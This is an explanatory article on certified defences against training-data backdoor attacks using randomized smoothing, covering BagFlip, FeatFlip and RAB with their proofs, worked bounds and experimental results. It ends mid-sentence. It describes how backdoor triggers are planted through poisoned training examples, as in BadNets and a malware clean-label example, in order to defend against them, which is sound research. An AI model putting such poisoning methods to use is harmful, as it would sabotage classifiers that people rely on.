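# Randomized smoothing against backdoor attacks: BagFlip and the defences that followed it

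## Backdoor attacks, certificates and smoothing at test time

A backdoor attack sabotages a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training examples, and the model learns to associate it with an answer the attacker has chosen. Whenever the attacker later adds the trigger to an input, the model returns that answer. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary data is unlikely to expose the attack.

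Randomized smoothing is a technique for proving that a prediction will survive a limited amount of tampering. It runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most frequent prediction. One can then calculate an amount of tampering that will not change this prediction. Researchers developed the technique in 2018 and 2019 for a simpler threat, an attacker who alters only the input to a trained model. From 2020 they extended it to backdoor attacks, where the method must randomly alter the training data as well. BagFlip, a 2022 defence, combines these alterations with random subsampling of the training set.

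### Three kinds of attack

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) introduces the problem with an example from malware detection. Suppose a security company trains a classifier on a large collection of programs, each labelled "benign" or "malicious". An attacker who can add files to that collection takes some harmless programs and inserts the same distinctive line of code into each. During training, the classifier learns to associate the line with the label "benign". The attacker then adds the line to a piece of malware, and the classifier labels it benign. According to earlier work on malware and source-code models cited in the paper, a few poisoned examples can be enough to install such a backdoor.

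This is called a clean-label attack because every label is true: the altered programs really are harmless. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker may change the labels too. BadNets is a dirty-label attack and, according to the survey *Backdoor Learning* by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), the first backdoor attack on deep learning. The attacker stamps a mark on some training images and gives them all one chosen label, the target label. In the survey's illustration, the mark is a black square in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit, and the target label is 0. The network still classifies clean digits correctly, but it classifies any digit with the black square as a 0.

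Two related kinds of attack each use half of this scheme. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the test input to a model that is already trained. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake it for a yield sign. In a trigger-less attack, the attacker changes only the training data, and the model then errs on unmodified inputs. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe such an attack on SpamBayes, an e-mail filter. The attacker adds many words from legitimate mail to messages that will be labelled "spam", so the trained filter gives legitimate mail a higher spam score.

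A backdoor attacker can do everything the other two can, and can also coordinate the two changes. The way developers gather data gives the attacker an opportunity. Goldblum and colleagues contrast ordinary computer security, which tries to keep outsiders away from a system, with dataset creation, which harvests material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. An attacker may need only to post corrupted files and wait for a web scraper to collect them.

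Li and colleagues distinguish this situation from two others, in which the victim hands the training to an outside platform or downloads a finished model. The defences discussed here address the first situation. They assume that the attacker can corrupt the dataset and that the defender controls the training, because the proof applies only if the defender trains in a particular way. They do not protect a company that downloads a model already containing a backdoor.

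### Why researchers want a proof

Lecuyer and colleagues note that most early defences against evasion attacks were best-effort and that attackers broke them soon after their introduction. One was model distillation, which later work defeated. Another group claimed that adversarial images would rarely fool a model in the real world, because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales them, but a later attack produced images that still fool the model after rotation and scaling. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training set, has held up best among the methods without proofs. Even with adversarial training, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, one can report only that a specific attack failed to change a prediction.

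Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, predicted that backdoor attacks and defences would also become a cat-and-mouse game. They could already point to Neural Cleanse, which tries to detect and reconstruct the trigger by solving an optimization problem. It had failed in later tests on triggers of different sizes, shapes or locations.

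A certificate is a proof, for one test input, that no attack within a given budget changes the prediction, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It guarantees nothing against an attacker who exceeds the budget or alters data in a way the budget does not describe. Li and colleagues, whose survey covers the field up to about 2022, judged certified defences generally weaker in practice than empirical ones, because real attacks usually violate the assumptions behind the proofs.

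### The definition of backdoor robustness

Zhang and colleagues treat training and prediction as a single function. Let D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)} be a training set of n examples, where xᵢ is a list of features and yᵢ is a label. Then A(D, x) is the label that the base learner A gives to the test input x after training on D. The base learner can be any deterministic procedure that takes a training set and a test input and returns a label, such as training a neural network or a random forest and using it to classify x.

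The attacker's budget has two parts. The first limits how the attacker may change a single example. Let π(x, y) be the set of all versions of the example (x, y) that the attacker may produce, including the unchanged one. Under feature flipping with budget s, this set contains every example that has the same label and differs from the original in at most s features, whatever the new values are. For black-and-white images and s = 1, the attacker may flip at most one pixel per image. Other choices of π allow changes to the label as well, or to the label alone.

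The second part limits how many examples the attacker may touch. Let S_r(D) be the set of all datasets that one can obtain from D by replacing at most r examples, each with one of its allowed versions. The base learner is robust to a backdoor attack on x if

A(D̃, x̃) = A(D, x) for every dataset D̃ in S_r(D) and every allowed version x̃ of the test input x.

If x̃ must equal x, the condition describes robustness to a trigger-less attack. If r = 0, so the training set is clean, it describes robustness to an evasion attack on up to s features. A backdoor certificate therefore implies both of these guarantees for the same r and s, which is one reason it is harder to obtain. The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof holds.

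In the malware case, x is the attacker's program before the extra line is added, and A(D, x) is "malicious" if the detector works. The certificate then guarantees that the detector still labels the program malicious with the line added, provided that the line changes at most s features and the attacker has altered at most r training programs. It guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so if the detector misclassifies the malware when trained on clean data, it will still misclassify it after an attack within those limits.

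The definition gives the same allowance s to training examples and to the test input. When the attacker can make different changes to each, Zhang and colleagues take the union of both sets of changes, which keeps the proof valid but defends against more than necessary. The definition also starts from a clean dataset, whereas a defender usually holds data that someone may already have poisoned. Since changing examples back is as easy as changing them, the guarantee also means that the prediction would have been the same if the attacker had left those r examples alone.

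Checking the condition separately for every possible poisoned dataset is infeasible. For a training set of 1,000 examples and r = 10, Zhang and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10³⁰ such datasets, and each would require its own training run. A certificate therefore needs an argument that covers them all at once, and randomized smoothing had already provided this kind of argument for evasion attacks.

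### Smoothing a classifier with Gaussian noise

An evasion attack makes a small, carefully chosen change to an input that moves it across the boundary between two classes. Smoothing replaces the single prediction with a vote. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most frequent label. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and the vote shares change little.

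Cao and Gong had used a version of this idea in 2017 without a guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues at Columbia derived the first certificate for it using differential privacy, which protects the individuals in a database by randomizing computations. When one record changes, the probability of any set of outcomes rises to at most e^ε times its original value plus a small amount δ. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, adds a layer of calibrated noise to a neural network and averages the network's scores over repeated runs. Under an attack of the permitted size, a leading label with average score a keeps a score of at least (a − δ)/e^ε, while a rival with score b rises to at most e^ε·b + δ. If the first bound exceeds the second, the attack cannot change the prediction. For example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, scores of 0.7 and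 0.2 become at worst about 0.42 and 0.34, so the certificate holds. If the rival's score is 0.3 instead, it could rise to about 0.50, so the certificate fails.

This bound is valid but loose, in the sense that the smoothed classifier always withstands more than the bound certifies. Cohen and colleagues replaced it with an exact one for Gaussian noise. Let f be any classifier, and let the smoothed classifier return the class that f is most likely to give to x plus noise, where the noise in every coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then no change to x of Euclidean length below

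R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

alters the smoothed prediction. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve below which a share p of the curve lies. If one knows only that the remaining votes go elsewhere, p_B is at most 1 − p_A and the formula shortens to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.90 gives a radius of about 0.64, a share of 0.99 gives 1.16 and a share of 0.999 gives 1.55.

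For two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove the radius by finding the worst-case classifier. The defender knows the vote share p_A on the noise cloud around x and needs to know how low the share could be on the cloud around x + δ, where δ is the attacker's change. Among all classifiers with share p_A on the first cloud, the one with the smallest share on the second has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share on the second cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.90, a change of length 0.5 can lower the share to about 0.61 and no further. Because this worst-case classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

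The argument assumes nothing about how f works, so the method applies to networks of any size. But f must classify noisy inputs well, so Cohen and colleagues train it on noisy images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their classifier with σ = 0.25 had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and 49% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. With σ = 1.00, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of images were correctly classified and certified at radius 3.0. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

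### Flipping features in place of Gaussian noise

Euclidean length is an awkward measure for a trigger because a trigger such as a line of code or a black square changes a few features completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Many features are also categorical, such as whether a program contains a certain instruction, and so are all training labels. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) adapted smoothing to such data in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*.

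In their scheme, each feature has K + 1 possible values. The noise leaves each feature unchanged with keep probability ρ and changes it to each of the K other values with flip probability γ = (1 − ρ)/K, independently of the other features. The defender again takes a vote over many noisy copies. The certificate now guarantees the prediction as long as the attacker alters at most a certain number of features, however large the changes are.

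There is no simple formula for that number. Lee and colleagues compute it with a lemma that goes back to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on statistical tests. The same lemma underlies the Gaussian proof and is central to BagFlip, so a small example follows.

### The Neyman–Pearson bound in four outcomes

In a simple example, the random alterations can produce only four outcomes, o₁ to o₄. Each is one complete noisy copy of the data, on which the base learner gives one definite answer. An attack on the data changes how likely each outcome is. Zhang and colleagues use the following numbers, where the likelihood ratio is an outcome's probability with clean data divided by its probability with attacked data.

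| Outcome | Probability on clean data | Probability on attacked data | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₃ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| o₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| o₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| o₄ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The defender has observed that the winning label receives 0.95 of the vote on clean data, but doesn't know which outcomes produce those votes. To find how small the share could become on attacked data, the defender constructs the worst base learner that is still consistent with 0.95 on clean data.

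That worst learner places its winning votes first where the ratio of clean to attacked probability is highest. It starts with o₃, which adds 0.4 to the clean share and only 0.1 to the attacked share. Next come o₁ and o₂, which have the same ratio and so form one group. Together they add 0.5 to each share, bringing the clean share to 0.9. The remaining 0.05 has to come from o₄, where each unit of clean probability corresponds to four units of attacked probability, so it adds 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 to the attacked share. The attacked share is then 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, the lowest possible for a base learner with a clean share of 0.95. Because 0.8 exceeds one half, the prediction is certified against this attack.

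We can also do the sum using the votes the defender has lost, which are 5% of the clean votes. In the worst case they are all in o₄, where the attack multiplies their weight by four, so the loss grows to 20%.

The general rule sorts the groups by falling likelihood ratio, with clean probabilities p₁, p₂, …, attacked probabilities q₁, q₂, … and ratios η₁ ≥ η₂ ≥ …. The worst learner fills the groups in that order until the clean vote share p runs out in some group i. The lower bound is then

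q₁ + … + qᵢ₋₁ + (p − p₁ − … − pᵢ₋₁)/ηᵢ.

In the example, the bound stays above one half for any clean share above 0.8. The calculation uses only the vote share and the two probabilities of each group, so it is valid for any base learner.

With random flips, an outcome that differs from the clean input in u features and from the attacked input in v features has likelihood ratio (ρ/γ)^(v−u), so all outcomes with the same v − u form one group. Features that the attacker does not change affect both distributions equally and cancel out of the ratio. If every feature is binary, ρ = 0.8 and the attacker changes one feature, the noisy copy shows the clean value of that feature with probability 0.8 when the input is clean and 0.2 when it is attacked. This gives one group with ratio 4 and one with ratio 0.25. Under the rule, the prediction is then safe if the clean vote share exceeds 0.875. The threshold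 rises to about 0.969 for two changed features and about 0.992 for three. The certified number of features is the largest one whose threshold the vote share exceeds.

The same count becomes slow when there are many features and many values per feature. The probabilities of single outcomes are too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so Lee and colleagues calculate with very large whole numbers. For inputs of ImageNet size, this took about four days for each noise level and each number of changed features, but the resulting threshold can be reused for every model and every image of that size.

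They tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, after reducing each pixel to black or white. The smoothed network classified 92.1% of test images correctly with a certificate against a change of one pixel. This share fell to 53.9% for three pixels and 9.7% for seven. On ImageNet, where the certificates count changes to individual colour values rather than whole pixels, the share was 53.8% for one changed value and 17.6% for seven.

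Lee and colleagues also checked how loose the bound is by searching through every possible one-pixel and two-pixel attack on MNIST. The share of images that were correctly classified and safe from attack was 95.4% for one pixel and 92.6% for two, compared with certified shares of 92.1% and 77.4%. The gap at two pixels arises because the lemma has to hold for even the worst possible classifier, and a trained network is not like that, so failing to certify an image does not show that an attack on it would succeed.

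### Estimating the vote shares

In practice, no one can calculate exactly how often a neural network gives a certain label under noise, so the defender estimates this vote share from samples. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then a fresh batch of 100,000 to estimate its share. The certificate uses the lower bound of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which the true share is very unlikely to fall below.

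Suppose N_y out of N samples vote for label y. The lower bound is the share at which N_y or more votes would occur with probability α. It equals the α-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters N_y and N − N_y + 1. With 950 votes out of 1,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.925. In the four-outcome example, the worst-case share on attacked data would then drop from 0.8 to 0.7, which is still enough to certify. The certificate is now probabilistic, with 99.9% confidence, because the bound has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the true share.

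The number of samples limits what a defender can prove. Even if all N votes agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/N), which is about 0.993 for 1,000 votes at α = 0.001. Using more votes is practical for evasion attacks because each vote requires only one run of a trained network. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes.

Backdoor defences need much more computation per vote because they randomly alter the training set, and each altered training set needs its own model. Zhang and colleagues use N = 1,000 models. Training a new thousand for every test input would take too much computation, so the defender trains them once and uses the same models to vote on all test inputs.

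Because the same models are reused across test inputs, an unlucky batch can produce misleading counts for many inputs at once. A confidence of 99.9% in each certificate also doesn't give 99.9% confidence that all of them are correct. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error α evenly among the m test inputs, so each interval uses α/m. The chance that any interval is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most α even if the errors depend strongly on one another.

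The correction weakens the certificates somewhat. With 10,000 test inputs, the size of the MNIST test set, the lower bound for 950 votes out of 1,000 falls from about 0.925 to 0.905, and the bound for a unanimous vote falls from 0.993 to 0.984. In the binary example with ρ = 0.8, three changed features required a share of about 0.992. A thousand unanimous votes would narrowly meet that requirement for a single test input, but not for 10,000 inputs that share the same models.

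With more than two classes, the defender can improve slightly on requiring more than half of the votes. Zhang and colleagues compute a lower bound on the winning label's probability and an upper bound on the runner-up's, use the Neyman–Pearson argument to adjust both for the attack, and certify the prediction if the lower bound stays above the upper bound. They also divide α by the number of labels.

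### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers one test input, so defences are usually compared by their certified accuracy over a whole test set. For backdoor and trigger-less attacks, Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracy at a poisoning fraction R, the number of poisoned examples as a percentage of the n training examples. It is the share of test inputs that the smoothed learner labels correctly and whose certified radius r is at least R% of n. With 60,000 training images, certified accuracy at R = 0.5 is the share of test images that are labelled correctly and whose labels provably would not change if up to 300 training images were poisoned. Normal accuracy is the share of test inputs labelled correctly, with or without a certificate.

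No attack within the budget can push accuracy on that test set below the certified accuracy, up to sampling error. Under a backdoor attack, certified accuracy can be well below normal accuracy even at R = 0, where the training set is clean. This is because the attacker can still change s features of the test input, and the prediction must stay the same under any such change.

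## Flipping features of the training set and the test input

Smoothing the test input protects a trained model against changes to that input, but a backdoor attacker also changes the training set. Poisoning the training set changes the prediction from A(D, x) to A(D̃, x), and adding the trigger to the test input then changes it to A(D̃, x̃). Noise on the test input limits only the second change.

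Suppose the security company from the malware example trains its detector on the poisoned programs and adds noise only when it classifies a new program. Suppose also that the attacker's line of code counts as one binary feature and the noise keeps each feature with probability 0.8. The line then survives in about 80% of the noisy copies, and the poisoned detector will probably label most of those copies benign. Stronger noise removes the line more often, but it also removes the features the detector uses to recognize malware. Even where an evasion certificate holds, it guarantees only that the line does not change this detector's prediction. The poisoning may have made the detector wrong about the program without the line as well.

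*BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) tested noise as a defence for backdoored neural networks that classify graphs, taking a majority vote over 100 noisy copies of each test graph. On graphs made from MNIST digits, their triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time when the noise was strong enough to lower ordinary accuracy from 90% to 60%. The experiment covered one attack and provided no certificates, and the noise altered only the nodes' features, not the connections between nodes.

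### Smoothing the whole training run

Wang and colleagues covered both steps of the attack by treating training as part of the function to be smoothed. Their method, which later papers call FeatFlip, puts every feature of every training example, then every training label, then every feature of the test input into one list. The base learner trains a model on the first two parts of the list, applies it to the third and returns a label. It is therefore a function from a list of discrete values to a label. The certificate of Lee and colleagues requires nothing more, so Wang and colleagues could apply it without proving anything new about neural networks or how they learn.

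*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) also treats the training set and the test input as one joint input. It accounts for random choices during training, such as a network's starting weights, by averaging over them.

FeatFlip works as follows:

1. Make a noisy copy of the training set by flipping its features and labels at random, with keep probability ρ.
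2. Train a model on the noisy copy.
3. Add the same kind of noise to the test input and classify it with this model.
4. Repeat the first three steps N times and return the label with the most votes.
5. Calculate a lower confidence bound on that label's vote share, and find the largest number of changes to the list that the bound can withstand.

The labels need noise because a dirty-label attacker changes them too, and the certificate covers only the parts of the data that receive noise.

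### What the radius counts

The certified radius in FeatFlip is a number of flips, where one flip changes a single entry of the list. Changing a pixel in a training image, a training label, or a pixel in the test image counts as one flip. If the radius is 2, the attacker can change any two entries without altering the prediction.

This differs from the radius r defined earlier, which is the number of poisoned examples, each with up to s changes. An attacker who makes s changes to each of r training examples and to the test input makes (r + 1)·s flips in total. A FeatFlip radius of 2 therefore covers one poisoned training example if s = 1. If s = 2, the changes to the test input use both flips, so the certificate covers no poisoning.

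A radius of 2 does not cover even the smallest BadNets attack. With a one-pixel trigger and one poisoned image, the attack takes three flips: the pixel in the training image, that image's label and the pixel in the test image. Two flips are enough only for a clean-label attack, which leaves the label unchanged.

With a single total, the defender need not guess how the attacker will divide the flips between features, labels and the test input. But a single total counts all flips equally, even though an attacker who controls the test input may find it much easier to change ten pixels there than to change ten images in someone else's training set. Rose and Oprea instead set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input.

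### The experiment with the digits 1 and 7

Wang and colleagues tested FeatFlip on 100 training images and 1,000 test images, drawn at random from the MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with every pixel reduced to black or white. Each image has 784 pixels, so the list has 78,400 training pixels, 100 training labels and the 784 pixels of one test image, or 79,284 entries in all. They used a two-layer neural network, a keep probability of 0.9 and N = 10,000 models, with a confidence level of 99.9%.

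With these settings, each model learns from images in which about 78 of the 784 pixels are wrong, and about 10 of its 100 labels are wrong too. It then classifies a test image that also has about 78 wrong pixels. The vote corrects many of the resulting errors, and Zhang and colleagues, who cite the results in their comparison with BagFlip, give a normal accuracy of 98%. But only 36% of the test images were both classified correctly and certified against any two flips.

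The large gap between 98% and 36% arises because a correct prediction needs only a majority of the votes, whereas a certificate for two flips needs near-unanimity. The Neyman–Pearson bound shows how near. Suppose the attacker makes m flips in binary data. In the worst case, all the votes that the winning label has lost come from noisy copies showing the attacker's value in all m places. With a keep probability of 0.9, each flip makes such copies nine times as likely, so the attack multiplies the lost share by 9ᵐ. The prediction is safe if the result stays below one half, which means that the lost share must be below 0.5/9ᵐ. (This formula holds for up to six flips.)

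The table below applies the formula to the experiment's settings. The last column gives the number of models needed if all of them voted for the same label, with the permitted error of 0.1% divided among 1,000 test images.

| Flips | Vote share required | Models needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | about 240 |
| 2 | 99.38% | about 2,200 |
| 3 | 99.931% | about 20,100 |
| 4 | 99.992% | about 181,000 |

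With 10,000 models, Wang and colleagues could not have certified any test image against three flips, even if all the models had agreed. Without the correction for testing 1,000 images, they would still have fallen just short. For two flips, the required share is 99.38%, which means about 9,970 of the 10,000 models have to agree after allowing for sampling error. The 36% is therefore the share of test images that almost every model got right, though each learned from a different noisy version of the same 100 images.

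Training more models would help very little, since covering each further flip takes about nine times as many models. Adding more noise lowers that factor, which falls to four when each pixel and label is kept with probability 0.8. But a fifth of all pixels and labels would then be wrong, and the models would probably agree less often.

Wang and colleagues concluded that randomized smoothing can certify robustness against backdoor attacks in theory, but that the existing methods had "limited effectiveness". They called for new theory and new methods.

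### From flips to a poisoning fraction

Zhang and colleagues' comparison lets the attacker change one feature or the label of each poisoned training example, and one feature of the test input. It lists FeatFlip with a certified accuracy of 36% at a poisoning fraction of R = 0, and 0% at R = 0.5 and R = 1. These results come from Wang and colleagues, who reported them by number of flips. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they converted flips to poisoning fractions.

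The zeros seem inconsistent with a training set of 100 images. One poisoned image is then 1% of the training set, and changing one pixel in it and one in the test image takes two flips. FeatFlip certified 36% of the test images against two flips, so its certified accuracy at R = 1 should be 36%. At R = 0 it should be at least as high, because with a clean training set the attacker can make only one flip.

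The zeros do make sense if the percentages refer to the full set of 1s and 7s, which contains 13,007 training images. Zhang and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues used only a subset of it. Half a percent of the full set is about 65 images, so the attacker would have 66 flips, far more than FeatFlip certified. On either reading, the guarantee covers one poisoned image with one changed pixel, and the percentage depends mainly on the number of clean images in the training set.

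### Why the method does not scale

FeatFlip trains every model on the whole training set, including every poisoned example. Random flips are the only protection, and they have to hide all of the attacker's changes at once.

Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the full set of 1s and 7s, changing one pixel in each of 130 training images and one in the test image, for a total of 131 flips. At a keep probability of 0.9, about 118 of these pixels still have the attacker's value in a typical noisy copy. If the data were clean, the noise would give only about 13 of them that value. The distributions of these two counts hardly overlap, and the certificate has to allow for a base learner that uses only these pixels and changes its answer when most of them have the attacker's value.

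For the two cases to overlap enough, the noise would have to be much stronger. By the same bound, 10,000 unanimous votes could certify 131 flips only if the noise flipped at least 43% of all pixels and labels. At 50%, black-and-white images and their labels are completely random, so even at 43% the models would have very little to learn from, yet they would all have to agree.

The problem grows with the dataset because, at a fixed poisoning fraction, ten times as many training examples mean about ten times as many flips. Zhang and colleagues attribute FeatFlip's weak certificates to the curse of dimensionality, the difficulties that grow with the number of features. They make the same criticism of RAB, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set.

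FeatFlip also needs a lot of memory to calculate its certificates. The method of Lee and colleagues sorts the noisy copies by the number of entries that differ from the clean list and the number that differ from the attacked list. Each number can be as large as the length of the list, so the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that length. The 79,284 entries in the experiment give about 6 billion pairs. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, or about 47 million entries, which give more than 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that FeatFlip would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for its table on full MNIST, and conclude that it cannot run on that dataset.

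A better way of counting could avoid most of this computation. Unchanged entries cancel out of the likelihood ratio, so the vote shares required in the table above depend only on the number of flips and the noise level, and would be the same for 100 training images or 60,000. But better counting would not reduce the number of flips in a realistic attack. The defender would also still have to train thousands of models on the full noisy dataset, and nearly all of them would have to predict the same label.

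## Gaussian noise on the whole training set: RAB and its variants

FeatFlip counts how many entries an attacker changes but ignores how much each one changes. That suits black-and-white pixels, but many features are numbers that an attacker can shift by a little or a lot. For such data, *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds Gaussian noise to the training set, so that the certificate covers changes up to a given total size. The paper appeared online shortly after FeatFlip and was published in 2023.

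Weber and colleagues present RAB as the first certified defence against backdoor attacks. They discount the work of Wang and colleagues as a technical report "without any evaluation or analysis", although it contains the experiment on the digits 1 and 7. In their survey, Li and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with the first step, and RAB with a more general framework and an analysis of how tight its bound is.

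### How RAB works

For a neural network, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training example, and leave the labels alone.
2. Train a model on this noisy copy.
3. Compute a hash of the trained model's file (a number that depends on every byte of it), use the hash as a random seed to draw one noise vector with the same σ, and store that vector with the model.
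4. Repeat the first three steps N times.
5. To classify a test input, add each model's stored vector to it before that model votes, and return the label with the most votes.
6. Calculate a lower confidence bound p_A on the winner's vote share and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's, and from these the certified radius.

The stored vector is there because models trained on noisy images do badly on noise-free ones. Since the hash fixes the vector, Weber and colleagues can treat it as part of the model's prediction rule rather than as more random noise. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the vector raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

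Let δᵢ be the attacker's change to the features of training example i, and ‖δᵢ‖ its Euclidean length. The prediction is certified if

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < R, where R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is the radius that Cohen and colleagues derived for evasion attacks, applied to the whole training set instead of one image. The training examples, joined end to end, form one long list of numbers with equally strong noise on each, and the attacker's changes form a vector in the same space.

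Weber and colleagues prove the result with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, put in terms of statistical tests. Imagine an observer who sees one noisy training set and has to decide whether the attacker changed it. Let β*(a) be the lowest possible chance of missing the attack for an observer who raises false alarms with probability at most a. The better the noise hides the attack, the higher β* is. Under attack, the winning label keeps a vote share of at least β*(1 − p_A), while any rival gets at most 1 − β*(p_B). The prediction is therefore safe if

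β*(1 − p_A) + β*(p_B) > 1.

With Gaussian noise, this condition reduces to the formula for R.

They also prove that the condition is tight, as the Gaussian radius is for evasion attacks. Any attack that violates the condition would change the smoothed prediction of some base learner with exactly the observed vote shares. For Gaussian noise and two classes, this worst-case learner measures how far the poisoned examples have moved in the attacker's chosen direction and compares the result with a threshold, and it uses no other information from the training set.

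### Why RAB certifies so few poisoned examples

Suppose the attacker makes a change of size ε to each of m training examples. The squares add up to m·ε², so the total change is √m·ε. If p_B is 1 − p_A, the certificate holds as long as

√m·ε < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), or equivalently m < (σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)/ε)².

With 1,000 models and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only about 0.993 on the vote share. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so with σ = 1, RAB can cover a total change of about 2.46. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by its full range is a change of size 1. The square of 2.46 is slightly more than 6, so the certificate covers six such changes in the entire training set.

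Weber and colleagues give a separate formula for an attacker who adds the same pattern δ to r examples:

‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

It leads to the same answer. With the numbers above, the pattern may have a size of just over 1 if r = 6, but only 0.93 if r = 7.

The certificate covers six unit changes at best. It covers two if 950 of the 1,000 models agree, and four if all of them agree but the defender corrects for using the same models on 10,000 test inputs. With a larger trigger, it covers fewer poisoned images. A square of four pixels, each changed by its full range, has size 2, so the certificate covers only one poisoned image even if the vote is unanimous.

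The table shows what it would take to cover more unit changes at σ = 1, without the correction for several test inputs.

| Unit changes | Vote share required | Models needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.28% | about 960 |
| 7 | 99.59% | about 1,700 |
| 10 | 99.92% | about 8,800 |
| 20 | 99.9996% | about 1.8 million |

A defender could instead use stronger noise, since R is proportional to σ. But with 1,000 unanimous models, covering a unit change to each of 600 images, or 1% of the 60,000 in the MNIST training set, would require σ of about 10. The noise on each pixel would then typically be about ten times the difference between black and white.

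As with FeatFlip, the formula does not depend on the size of the training set, so the six images may be 10% of a training set of 60 or 0.01% of one with 60,000. Extra clean examples help only if they make the models agree more often.

RAB does much better against faint triggers. At ε = 0.1, the same radius of 2.46 covers 606 poisoned images, because a change one-tenth as large uses one-hundredth as much of the squared radius.

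This advantage depends on the Gaussian shape of the noise. Weber and colleagues also derive a certificate for uniform noise, spread evenly over an interval of width w. Each changed feature contributes a factor of 1 − |change|/w, and the product of these factors must exceed 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2. With uniform noise of standard deviation 1 and the same unanimous vote, the certificate covers one unit change but narrowly fails to cover two. For one-pixel changes of size 0.1, the limit is 23 images, compared with 606 under Gaussian noise. Weber and colleagues use Gaussian noise in their experiments because it gives the larger radius.

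### Which two situations the certificate compares

The definition of backdoor robustness given earlier starts from a clean training set and a clean test input, and requires A(D̃, x̃) = A(D, x). RAB's certificate has a different starting point. Let g be the smoothed classifier, Ω the trigger in the test input and Δ the collection of changes to the training features. Within the radius, Weber and colleagues guarantee that

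g(x + Ω, D + Δ) = g(x + Ω, D).

The test input is the same on both sides and contains the trigger. On the left, the defender has trained on data that contain the attacker's patterns, and on the right, on the same data with the patterns removed.

The labels are also identical in both datasets. In Weber and colleagues' threat model, the attacker adds a pattern to some training examples and relabels them, but the comparison dataset differs only in lacking the pattern. For example, an image of a 1 that the attacker has marked and relabelled as 0 becomes an unmarked image of a 1, still labelled 0. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that RAB can remain vulnerable to attacks that flip labels.

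In the malware example, every label is correct, so only the features matter. The certificate guarantees that the detector gives the malware containing the extra line the same label it would have given if nobody had planted that line in the training programs. The malware could still get a different label without the line. If the line would cause even a detector trained on clean programs to misclassify the malware, the attack succeeds even though the certificate holds.

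RAB thus certifies a test input, which may contain a trigger, only against changes to the training data. Any certificate against trigger-less attacks gives the same guarantee if the defender computes it for the triggered input. This is useful in practice because the defender has only the input that arrives and cannot tell whether it contains a trigger. But a certificate for the unmodified input x does not cover x + Ω.

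Later authors disagree about what RAB covers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena et al., 2026) states that some works use a notion of backdoor robustness that does not cover joint changes to training and test data, and it appears to count RAB among them. Zhang and colleagues, however, compare BagFlip with RAB as a defence against backdoor attacks. Rose and Oprea treat RAB as a special case of their own method, which adds independent noise to the test input and certifies against joint changes.

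Both readings have support in the text of *RAB*, because it contains two results. The general theorem does cover joint changes. It starts from the prediction g(x, D) and gives a condition under which g(x + Ω, D + Δ) is the same. If the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the test input as well, the condition becomes

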